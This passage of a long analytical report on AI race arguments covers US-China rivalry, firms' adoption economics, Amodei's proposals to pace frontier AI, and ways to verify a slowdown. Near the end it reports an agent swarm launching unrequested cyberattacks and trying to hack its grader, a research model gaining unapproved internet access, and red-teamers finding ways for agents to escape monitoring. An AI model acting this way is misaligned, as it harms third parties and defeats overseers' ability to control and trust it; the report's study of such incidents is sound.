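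Abiri argues that a country that drops its safeguards makes itself easier to attack. Without screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for example, terrorists could more easily use AI to make a biological weapon and attack even the country with the best model. He also answers the argument that democracies must reach AGI first so that it reflects their values. If a company builds AGI without strong security, he argues, an authoritarian state can steal the model and remove its safeguards instead of building its own.

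This is a good argument for some rules. A requirement to guard a model against theft protects both the public and the national lead, so even someone committed to racing should want it. A rule that made every developer wait a year before releasing a model would be much harder to defend to someone who thinks China is close behind. People arguing over whether regulation would lose the race often fail to distinguish between such rules.

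### If the rival really is racing

A supporter of racing can accept much of this and still argue that one mistake would be worse than the other. If the United States races against a China that isn't racing, it wastes money and needlessly gives up some caution. If it slows down while China is secretly racing, it may discover its mistake too late to correct it. The scientists who feared a German bomb turned out to be wrong, but it would have been reckless to assume so in 1939.

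This is the best reply to Ó hÉigeartaigh because it does not require proof that China is racing. A modest chance is enough if the loss would be permanent. But Rendall and colleagues argue that racing when China is not could also bring a permanent disaster, and a needless one, if it led to nuclear war or to an AI beyond human control. Fear of an irreversible mistake is then no longer a reason to prefer racing, and the choice depends on how likely each disaster is.

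Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that a comfortable lead makes AI safer because the leader can use part of it for extra safety work at the crucial moment. Rendall and colleagues reply that he takes for granted that China would let the United States reach that moment without attacking, and that the American government would then choose to slow down. They see little sign that an administration that talks of dominance would do so.

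A government can guard against a rival that is secretly racing without joining the race. It can protect its laboratories from theft, keep enough chips and researchers to speed up if necessary, and pay for good intelligence about the rival. During the missile gap, satellites cost far less than a thousand missiles and did more to show whether the Soviet Union was racing. Rendall and colleagues also propose that the United States share what it learns about keeping AI under control, as it shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Such sharing helps even if China is racing, because no country gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligent machine.

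How much insurance is enough depends partly on how much warning a government would get. A Chinese sprint would probably leave some traces.

| Where to look | What a sprint for AGI would probably bring | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The state pools chips from many companies in one project | No concerted move by May 2026 |
| Publication | Leading laboratories stop releasing their best models | Several still publish strong models |
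| Official goals | Top leaders set a target date for AGI | The 2026 plan promises only to "explore" it |
| Researchers | Travel bans and secret work | Reports of travel warnings |
| Regulation | The strongest models skip the security checks | The 2023 rules still require them |

No single trace would be conclusive. Moonshot might stop publishing its models because it wanted customers to pay for them, and a travel warning could be a precaution against arrest. Several such changes within a few months would be much stronger evidence, especially if new data centres were drawing large amounts of power and no company was selling the output. If China has only a tenth of America's computing power, it would probably need time to build or buy more before it could outpace the leading American companies. That should give some warning, unless Chinese researchers found a method that needed far fewer chips.

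It will be harder to find out whether American talk is pushing China into a race. The most useful evidence would be Chinese officials' explanations for spending more or dropping a safety rule, particularly in documents meant for other officials. If they cited American plans to dominate AI, the security dilemma would explain their decisions. If they cited a shortage of chips or a slow economy, they would probably be acting mostly for reasons of their own.

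## What organisations lose by waiting to adopt AI

Most organisations will never train a frontier model, and the rivals they worry about are more likely to be nearby than in China. For them, the race argument is that they must adopt AI now or fall behind. *Adopt or Be Undercut* (2026) makes a particularly strong version of it for listed companies and public bodies. Directors have a duty to run an efficient business, and each company that cuts its costs with AI lowers the benchmark for everyone else. On this view, companies that refuse AI eventually disappear. Even companies that only give their existing staff AI tools are trapped, because competitors designed around AI can undercut them.

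For an organisation that uses AI without developing it, the argument depends almost entirely on how much it loses by waiting.

### Why an early start might pay

Organisations, like people, get better at using AI by using it. A law firm that starts today finds out which contracts a model misreads, rewrites its templates and teaches its junior lawyers what to check. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) trace recent productivity gains from AI to this kind of durable, firm-specific knowledge, which economists call organisation capital. Data can build up too. An insurer that records which of its AI's decisions staff corrected has data that no competitor can buy.

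A latecomer may also lose customers for good. A client who leaves for a cheaper accountant probably won't come back a year later when the old firm matches the price, because moving the books again is a nuisance.

AI is also improving so quickly that an organisation can badly misjudge it. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its Claude Fable 5.2. A design studio that tried an agent in 2025, found it useless and stopped paying attention would now be wrong about its own market.

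### Why waiting might pay

The same figures support waiting. A studio that built its work around an agent in October 2025 would have spent most of its effort on a tool that failed 97 projects in 100, and later models would have made many of its workarounds unnecessary. It might also have chosen the wrong supplier, since Anthropic reported scores of about 21 per cent for two other leading models. Rapid progress therefore favours an early start only if what an organisation learns from one model still helps with the next. That is probably true of knowing which jobs are worth handing over, but not of knowing how to correct a particular model's mistakes.

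A latecomer can usually buy the same performance for less, and it can hire people who have already learned from mistakes at other organisations. Sometimes an early adopter can't succeed at all. In *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*, Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) give the example of drug companies whose first attempts to find medicines with AI fell short because the biological data were fragmented or inaccessible. No single company could fix that, but once large shared databases existed, AI became much more useful to all of them.

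Undoing a bad system can cost far more than installing it. In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to calculate what welfare recipients supposedly owed. The scheme, which did not use AI, crudely averaged people's incomes and produced unlawful debts for hundreds of thousands of people. The government had to cancel or repay well over A$1 billion. Starting later, after more testing, would have delayed some savings but avoided most of the harm.

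### An accountancy firm with a year to spare

Suppose an accountancy firm can adopt AI now or in a year. Setting it up costs $400,000 now but only $250,000 in a year, because the software will be cheaper and other firms will have found the pitfalls. An early adopter gains nothing in its first year, while staff are learning. A latecomer has better tools, so it gains a little in its first year of use and catches up after that. These figures are invented and ignore interest.

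| | Adopt now | Adopt in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | −400 | −250 |
| Gain in year 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gain in year 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Gain in year 3 | 300 | 300 |
| Gain in year 4 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 450 |

Waiting is better by $50,000, but only because the firm catches up in year 3. If it waits and gains $200,000 that year instead of $300,000, its total falls to $350,000 and adopting now is better. Adopting now is also slightly better if waiting loses the firm clients worth $20,000 a year in profit from year 2 onwards, which reduces the total from waiting to $390,000.

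If an early adopter's first system is bad and the firm has to spend $150,000 to replace the software, adopting now is worth only $250,000. Waiting is then the better choice, even for a firm that loses those clients and is still behind in year 3, because that firm still ends up with $290,000.

The firm can also buy a few subscriptions now, let its staff experiment and put off the expensive part. Many companies seem to be doing this. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that adoption was widespread but shallow, and consisted mostly of subscriptions. Waiting was also still normal recently. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a US Census Bureau survey, 18 per cent of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The share was between 50 and 60 per cent among very large firms in information,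 finance and professional services, so whether waiting is unusual depends heavily on a firm's industry and size.

### How fast programmers learn

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company reviews before accepting. It compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed to account for company-wide trends.

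The company reached its target in the tenth month, when the average active developer made 44.3 pull requests, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI may not explain the whole increase, because part of it occurred among all developers at once. He et al. estimate that AI raised the number of pull requests by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.09. Few companies could expect as much, since this one was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Its bill for the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. A model may get cheaper for a given task, but people then use it for many more tasks.

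In one study, developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising as they used it more. This supports the argument from learning by doing, but it gives early starters only a modest lead. In the more conservative of the study's two main models, output rises by about 1.7 per cent each time the total code a developer has written with AI doubles. A developer who has written a tenth as much code with AI as a colleague would therefore be about 6 per cent behind, and could make up much of the difference in a few months of heavy use. Even that may overstate the value of experience, because developers also write more code with AI when they are having a productive spell.

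Other changes take longer to copy. Code review became the bottleneck, so the company rebuilt it around automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. The share of code changes that the company later had to reverse did not rise, though that would not reveal every kind of defect. A competitor can quickly buy the same software, but it would still have to learn from experience which code changes are safe to approve without human review.

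The age of the project mattered as well. Adoption raised output by about 44 per cent in projects begun since 2022. In older projects the estimated gain was 12 per cent, which could be due to chance. A bank running on thirty-year-old programs may therefore lose much less by waiting than a start-up would.

More code does not mean proportionately more products. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. It matched each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then traced the tool's effect from writing code to releasing software.

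| Tools adopted | Rise in batches of code changes |
|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete, and agents that work alongside the developer | 140% |
| Both of these, and agents that work alone | 180% |

With all three kinds of tool, the number of projects rose by only 50 per cent and the number of releases by 30 per cent. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but no increase in their total use.

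A software company that waited to adopt AI faces competitors who make almost three times as many batches of code changes but only about 30 per cent more releases. The study attributes this gap to weak links, the slower steps that hold back the whole project. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it instant, the project still takes half as long as before, because people have to review, test and launch the product. The company's disadvantage is serious but not hopeless, though it could grow if AI takes over more of the reviewing. The study leaves out most of the software that companies write for their own use.

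### Early adopters and everyone else

Outside software, many early adopters of AI became less productive at first. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey tens of thousands of manufacturers about 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was common. A typical use was software that spots defects in photographs of finished goods. Productivity was initially 1.33 per cent lower for each standard deviation increase in a plant's AI use (standard deviation is a common measure of how much plants differ). A method designed to isolate cause and effect gave a loss of about 44 per cent, but only for businesses that could easily have gone either way on adopting AI, and McElheran and colleagues don't think it was typical.

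The manufacturers that got through this dip then grew faster than others on average. Economists call this pattern a J-curve because its graph falls before it rises. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with roughly 2 per cent more growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. This is some of the better evidence for an early-mover gain, but it has a serious limitation because it counts only the businesses that survived. Older plants did much worse, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. A factory could try to avoid that mistake whether it adopts early or late.

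Banks may be in the dip now. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) covers 809 American financial institutions and estimates that adopting generative AI lowered the average adopter's return on equity, its profit relative to the money shareholders have put in, by 4.28 percentage points. The study interprets this as investment that will pay off later, but the payoff is a prediction. The estimated drop is surprisingly large, since American banks usually earn around 10 to 12 per cent. Other troubles at those banks may account for some of it, although the study's placebo tests found no problem. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) also finds a J-curve in profits among large companies that have built AI deeply into their operations, but little effect on productivity.

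*AI, Productivity, Innovation* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of what non-adopters lose. Using data on 2,600 innovative American public companies from 2011 to 2021, it estimates that AI raised adopters' productivity by 8.87 per cent and lowered non-adopters' by 0.7 per cent. Non-adopters' main loss was therefore the gain they missed. That would still hurt them in an industry where adopters used their higher productivity to cut prices.

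Babina and colleagues date the gains differently. They find AI investment was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) gives their figures for 2018 to 2024, when companies whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 7.5 percentage points more productivity growth over the six years. The two studies may disagree because they measure AI in different ways. If Babina and colleagues are right, companies that ignored AI in the early 2010s missed little, but those that waited later missed more.

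A Chinese study offers only suggestive evidence that a company can adopt AI too soon. Zeng and colleagues divided listed companies into those that recruited AI specialists in 2016 or 2017 and those that did not. Companies generally got more out of AI in fields where the technology was already well developed, but this advantage was statistically clear only in the second, "late" group. The early group was much smaller, which makes its estimate less certain, and the gap between the two estimates is small enough that it could be due to chance. The late group also includes companies that may never have adopted AI.

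Any comparison between adopters and non-adopters can mislead, because strong companies tend to adopt first. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) found that the earliest public companies to adopt ChatGPT were already larger and more highly valued than average. If these companies later do well, AI may have had little to do with it.

In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues' *Firm Data on AI* (2026), executives at more than 80 per cent of firms reported that AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey doesn't cover the agents of late 2026, which can do far more than the tools most firms were using, so a company can't safely assume that it will lose as little by waiting over the next year as it did over the last.

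### Does fear of rivals drive adoption?

In a survey of chief executives that APMdigest summarised, 64 per cent agreed that the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. Only 25 per cent of their AI projects had delivered the return they expected. A survey by BCG, a consultancy that sells advice about AI, found that Western chief executives were more likely than Asian ones to say they were investing under pressure or to avoid falling behind.

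*Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, reports an experiment from late 2025 in which 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI. On average, their guesses for their own country were 14 percentage points too low. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the true figures, so all these firms learned was that more of their competitors were buying AI than they had thought. They planned to put 10.13 per cent of their investment into AI over the next year, compared with 8.33 per cent for the other firms.

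When a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic competitors to invest, it raised its own planned share by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign competitors had no clear effect, so telling a Portuguese manufacturer about AI adoption in Germany may not persuade it to buy AI.

The evidence is mixed. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms. News of competitors' adoption made firms more likely to plan to use robots but had no significant effect on their plans for AI, though the study could not rule out a modest one. Both experiments measured firms' intentions, which may differ from what they did.

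A firm can copy a competitor without fearing it. A hotel owner who hears that the hotel next door has bought an AI booking system may buy one for fear of losing guests, or because they conclude that it probably works. Only the first motive makes adoption a race. Baumann and colleagues found a stronger response in more competitive markets, which points towards fear. Cullen and colleagues found signs of the opposite, but these were too imprecise to rely on. Both motives probably matter, and managers may not be able to tell which is driving them.

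Students feel the same pressure. In *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a study of a liberal arts college, some students said they started using AI because classmates who used it were getting better grades. The most common reason, though, was to save time.

### Eisikovits's answer, sector by sector

In *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, the philosopher Nir Eisikovits (2024) examines the advice to adopt AI or fall behind in business, higher education, science and medicine, and national security. He thinks the argument is much the same wherever people make it, but much weaker in some fields than in others. He wrote in November 2024, and his argument about business has aged worst. He said nobody had yet shown that AI delivered significant productivity gains to the firms using it, and cited a report in The Economist that it had had almost no economic impact. The studies of programmers now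 show large gains, at least in the amount of code, and Babina and colleagues find gains across companies. He would still be right that many firms have gained little from their spending on AI.

His argument about universities has held up better. He asked why they should give up the student essay, which teaches people to think, just because teachers can no longer tell who wrote it. Better models make that question more urgent. Students already use AI, so universities can't wait for it to arrive, but they can decide how to teach and examine. In *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, Furze has a good reply to the claim that schools must train pupils in AI or leave them behind. He has never met a final-year pupil in Australia who can't use a smartphone, yet he knows of no school that teaches pupils how. If AI tools keep getting easier to use, a pupil who learns to write first can pick them up later.

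In medicine, Eisikovits accepted that AI was helping with protein structures, scans and drug discovery, but pointed out that it had failed to predict which covid cases would become severe. Software has improved since, so the failure is weak evidence of what a hospital could buy today. He also worried that doctors trusted AI over their own better judgement. More accurate software may make this worse, because people stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

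He found the argument most persuasive in national security, where a rival's autonomous weapons could be a real danger. Even there, he thought governments that gave in to it completely would neglect arms control and the poorer countries where the great powers might use such weapons.

Eisikovits concluded that organisations should adopt AI piecemeal. This approach suits public services especially well, because they have few rivals. A taxpayer can't switch to a faster tax office, and few patients choose a hospital for its transcription software. Waiting still means longer queues and higher costs for the public, and some staff may leave for places with better tools. But a tax office that adopts a good system two years late still gets nearly all of its later benefits, and if it adopts a bad one early, the people it serves can't go elsewhere. *We should all be Luddites* (Brookings, 2025) criticises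 the introduction of AI into schools and public services with little democratic oversight, and a slower start would leave more time for that oversight.

Eisikovits used smartphones to show that people can change course. For 15 years they seemed a fact of life, and then American school districts began to ban them. The bans have lasted and spread, and by the end of 2025 more than 30 states had laws or policies restricting phones in schools. The results are more mixed than supporters hoped. The economists David Figlio and Umut Özek reported in 2025 that in a large Florida district, suspensions rose in the first year of a ban and test scores rose modestly in the second. The same year, Goodyear and colleagues compared 30 secondary schools in England and found that pupils' mental wellbeing was no better where phone rules were strict.

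The phone bans are good evidence that schools can reverse the adoption of a technology, but weaker evidence that doing so undoes the harm Eisikovits had in mind. The bans were also fairly easy to introduce, because the phones belonged to the pupils, lessons did not depend on them, and no school fell behind its neighbours by removing them. A hospital would find it much harder to stop using AI if it had moved its records, rotas and billing onto one company's system and let go of the staff who used to do that work.

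## Whether competitors can slow down together

The advice to adapt assumes that rivals cannot slow down together. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that they try. His plan, which he calls pacing, is to slow the growth of frontier AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. He accepts that American companies compete with each other and with China, and he does not expect anyone to give up AI, but he treats the speed of development as something people can choose.

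### Amodei's two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that slowing AI made little sense when people first called for it in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so using them to study the risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He gave two reasons for changing his mind.

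Amodei thinks AI progress has been drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI has become much better at building AI. Companies use their models to develop the next ones, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He fears that if this continues unchecked, AI systems will improve faster than people can learn to understand and control them.

The other reason is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents launched unrequested cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack the program that graded its work. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was small. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaves just as badly could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions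 of dollars in damage. The incident is good evidence that developers can lose control of their agents, but the timetable is Amodei's guess.

His plan has three steps, which could overlap. First, every frontier company would give embedded evaluators, who are outside experts, much the same access as employees so that they could check whether the company keeps its safety promises and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify the other side's compliance. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

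Amodei thinks that spending even one or two extra years on making AI reliably do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined an American law based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
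2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. After a company develops a significantly more capable model, it waits, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using that model to improve the capabilities of future ones.
5. The government paces the frontier, for instance by blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

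Under this outline the government could stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as well as from selling it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying federal law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely.

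The waiting period is the most novel of the five. Suppose a developer takes four months to produce each new model and relies on the latest one for its research. If it had to leave each model unused for three months, a new generation could take up to seven months instead of four. In practice the delay would be much shorter than three months, because its researchers would keep working with the previous model while they waited.

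Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effect of such waits using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. If the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if developers kept to it throughout. Postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would add a delay of only two or three days. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, but they suggest that limiting how companies use their best models delays automation more than a gap between training runs does.

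Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what a government should limit. Amodei's fifth principle requires officials to judge whether a model's safeguards have improved enough, and the science of assessing such risks is too immature to settle the arguments that will follow. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to enforce because inspectors can measure computing power. It is also cruder, since it holds back careful and careless research equally and has to fall as researchers learn to do more with less computing power.

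### Slowing down without losing the lead

Bauschard reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power. Amodei therefore accepts most of the race argument, but unlike Trump and Johnson, he thinks a country can give up some of its lead to be more cautious.

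Bauschard thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control while assuming that it would obey Beijing. This is a little unfair, because Amodei wrote that Chinese projects would risk losing control, and that "even if they avoid those risks" they could dominate democracies militarily.

The more a follower learns from the leader, the less of its lead the leader loses by slowing down. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead, measured in months of normal progress, and go at half speed for a year, making six months' worth of progress. If Chinese developers continue at full speed, they make twelve months' worth and cut the lead to two months. But if half of Chinese progress comes from copying American models, and that half also slows to half speed, they make nine months' worth and the lead is still five months. Nobody knows how much of Chinese progress comes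 from copying, and *America First* presents its own argument for such an effect as speculation.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the real American advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than a research lead of a few months. As AI systems do more of the research, a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so it could probably make up lost ground quickly. Parrack considers a case in which China pools its chips in one project while American companies keep theirs apart. If four American companies divided the American total equally, each would still have more than twice as much computing power as all of China. A failure of export controls during a slowdown would be a more serious problem, because the argument depends on the nine-to-one ratio.

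The delays Lifland estimates are short enough to fit within a lead of up to nine months, the figure Ahmed gave in November. But Lifland thinks people need many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, and no American lead is that long. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Lifland would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible. Much of this disagreement is about how long the safety work will take. If Amodei is right that it needs a year or two, the United States might do much of it within its lead, but if Lifland is right, China would have to slow down too.

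It will be hard to get China to agree to Amodei's terms. He wants the United States to seek cooperation on safety while "holding the line on export controls", so China would have to help slow the race while remaining behind in it. Chinese state media called his September proposal containment, an understandable reaction to that combination. Few governments would agree to stay behind without getting something in return, and China most obviously wants advanced chips, which Amodei refuses to offer.

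### Who should do the pacing?

Altman and Musk backed the September essay. Trump and Johnson opposed it, and Leavy (2026) sided with them in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, criticises Amodei from the opposite direction in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but he does not think anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that technologies develop towards whatever makes money, which regulation can change, so he does not want AI companies to set their own pace.

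He points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow the race down. Karpf's newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) added that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone the sale. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a value of more than $2 trillion, while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions". But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and it could spend that money on chips just as it could the proceeds of a share sale.

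Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture has some basis, since risk assessments and resident evaluators cost a small developer proportionately more than a large one. But self-interest does not easily explain other parts of the November outline. A company that wanted only to protect its position would not invite fifty states to pass stricter laws or ask for a regulator that could block its models.

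Karpf has a better objection to the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Karpf replies that bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited by Anthropic can reveal a broken promise but cannot fine anyone for it. Amodei had already called on governments to require evaluators, and the November outline would give the government power to act on what they find. Until Congress passes something like it, companies that ignore their evaluators risk only embarrassment.

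### An accord, a hotline and a draft bill

On 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's first essay, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now prefers to AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signers as Amodei, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

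The accord sets out four layers of control. Companies should monitor what their frontier models can do and whether they behave as intended, and should prevent the models from hacking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should each check that these controls work. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves, though the text allows that laws may eventually follow. Basu reported that Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility". It is a very small step towards pacing because it doesn't limit how fast anyone goes. Each company also chooses its own controls, so an auditor could confirm that they work as designed even if the design is inadequate.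 The companies promised to meet regularly to set common standards, which might in time produce a shared minimum.

Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had met in Washington a few days before. The White House said they agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). ABC News reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing did not immediately comment, though Xi said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

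Such a channel could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not slow either side down. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests everywhere but underground. Talking helped, but both countries kept building missiles for another two decades.

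The proposal closest to compulsory pacing is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress with one Republican backer, which Transformer described in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, and in September Amodei feared a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, the limits would come too late even if Congress passed the bill and Trump signed it immediately.

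### What companies have done alone

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough by its own published standards. It then withdrew its unilateral commitments to pause. It said that if one careful developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

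This is the replaceability argument, and Anthropic gave up its best-known promise when it accepted it. In an assurance game, one would expect this decision from a company that has little confidence in its rivals. It is also consistent with Amodei's later call for everyone to slow down together. But a company that abandons a promise when keeping it looks disadvantageous gives its rivals less reason to trust the next one. A November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", cites the withdrawal. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures.

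Anthropic has since taken on less demanding commitments. Evaluators reduce its secrecy somewhat and a 14-day wait slows it a little, but neither would force it to stop while a competitor caught up. Amodei also argues that a careful company can influence others by example, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a leading company, and that a leading company also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but thinks the acceleration matters more. In his view, Anthropic draws others into a race to superintelligence, and the safety standards at the "top" are still woefully inadequate.

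OpenAI has twice paused some of its AI training. According to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026), on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

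No rival visibly gained from OpenAI's 11-day pause. In November, Artificial Analysis still ranked an OpenAI model second on its index. This is evidence against the strongest form of the race argument, that even a short delay is ruinous. But 11 days is only about 3 per cent of a year, and outsiders can't tell how much further OpenAI would have got without the pause.

The pauses also don't show whether OpenAI would hold back because of a risk that all the companies share. An airline that finds cracks in the wings of its aircraft will ground them whatever its competitors do, because a crash would ruin the company. OpenAI was in much the same position when it lost control of a research model. Pacing means slowing down even when a company's own models seem to be behaving, which is harder to justify to investors. Still, OpenAI stopped its largest training runs for 11 days and then restarted them,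 which shows that stopping is technically simple.

### What inspectors could check

An agreement to slow down is worth little if one side can cheat unnoticed, as the Soviet Union did under the Biological Weapons Convention. Verifying an AI slowdown would require counting chips, examining what they are doing, and placing people inside the companies.

Counting chips works because frontier training needs so many. Suppose a training run takes 10²⁷ calculations, and each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice. With 100,000 chips, the run takes about nine and a half months. With 1,000 hidden chips, it would take 79 years. Inspectors could therefore miss a small stockpile without much harm, and a large one is difficult to hide. But small stockpiles become more useful as training methods improve. If researchers cut the calculations needed for the same training by two-thirds each year, then after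 three years the hidden chips could complete it in about three years.

The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training, so that inspectors could check how the chips were used. The developer would later give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and they would repeat parts of it to see whether the results matched the snapshots. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the declared chips were doing forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95 per cent of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The sample would not include chips that a country had never declared, so inspectors would still need sales records and satellite pictures to look for those.

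Neither method would enforce a waiting period. A company breaks the waiting period when its researchers use a new model to help develop the next one, and from outside this looks like any other use of a data centre. Only someone who can see the company's internal tools would notice, so Amodei's fourth principle depends on his third.

| Promise | What inspectors would need | What they have in December 2026 |
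|---|---|---|
| A cap on computing power | Sales records, chip locations, electricity use | Rough national estimates |
| No training run above a set size | Training records and the right to repeat parts of them | Whatever a developer chooses to show |
| A wait before a new model helps with research | People inside the company | Voluntary evaluators at Anthropic |
| No secret project | Spies, satellites, whistleblowers | The same methods governments use for weapons |

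Outsiders with good access can find real problems. METR, the evaluation group that Amodei names as an example, described one such case in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026). A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors the AI agents it uses internally. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and learned that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models. However, the researchers needed OpenAI's permission to run the test, and it did not cover how fast the company was developing AI.

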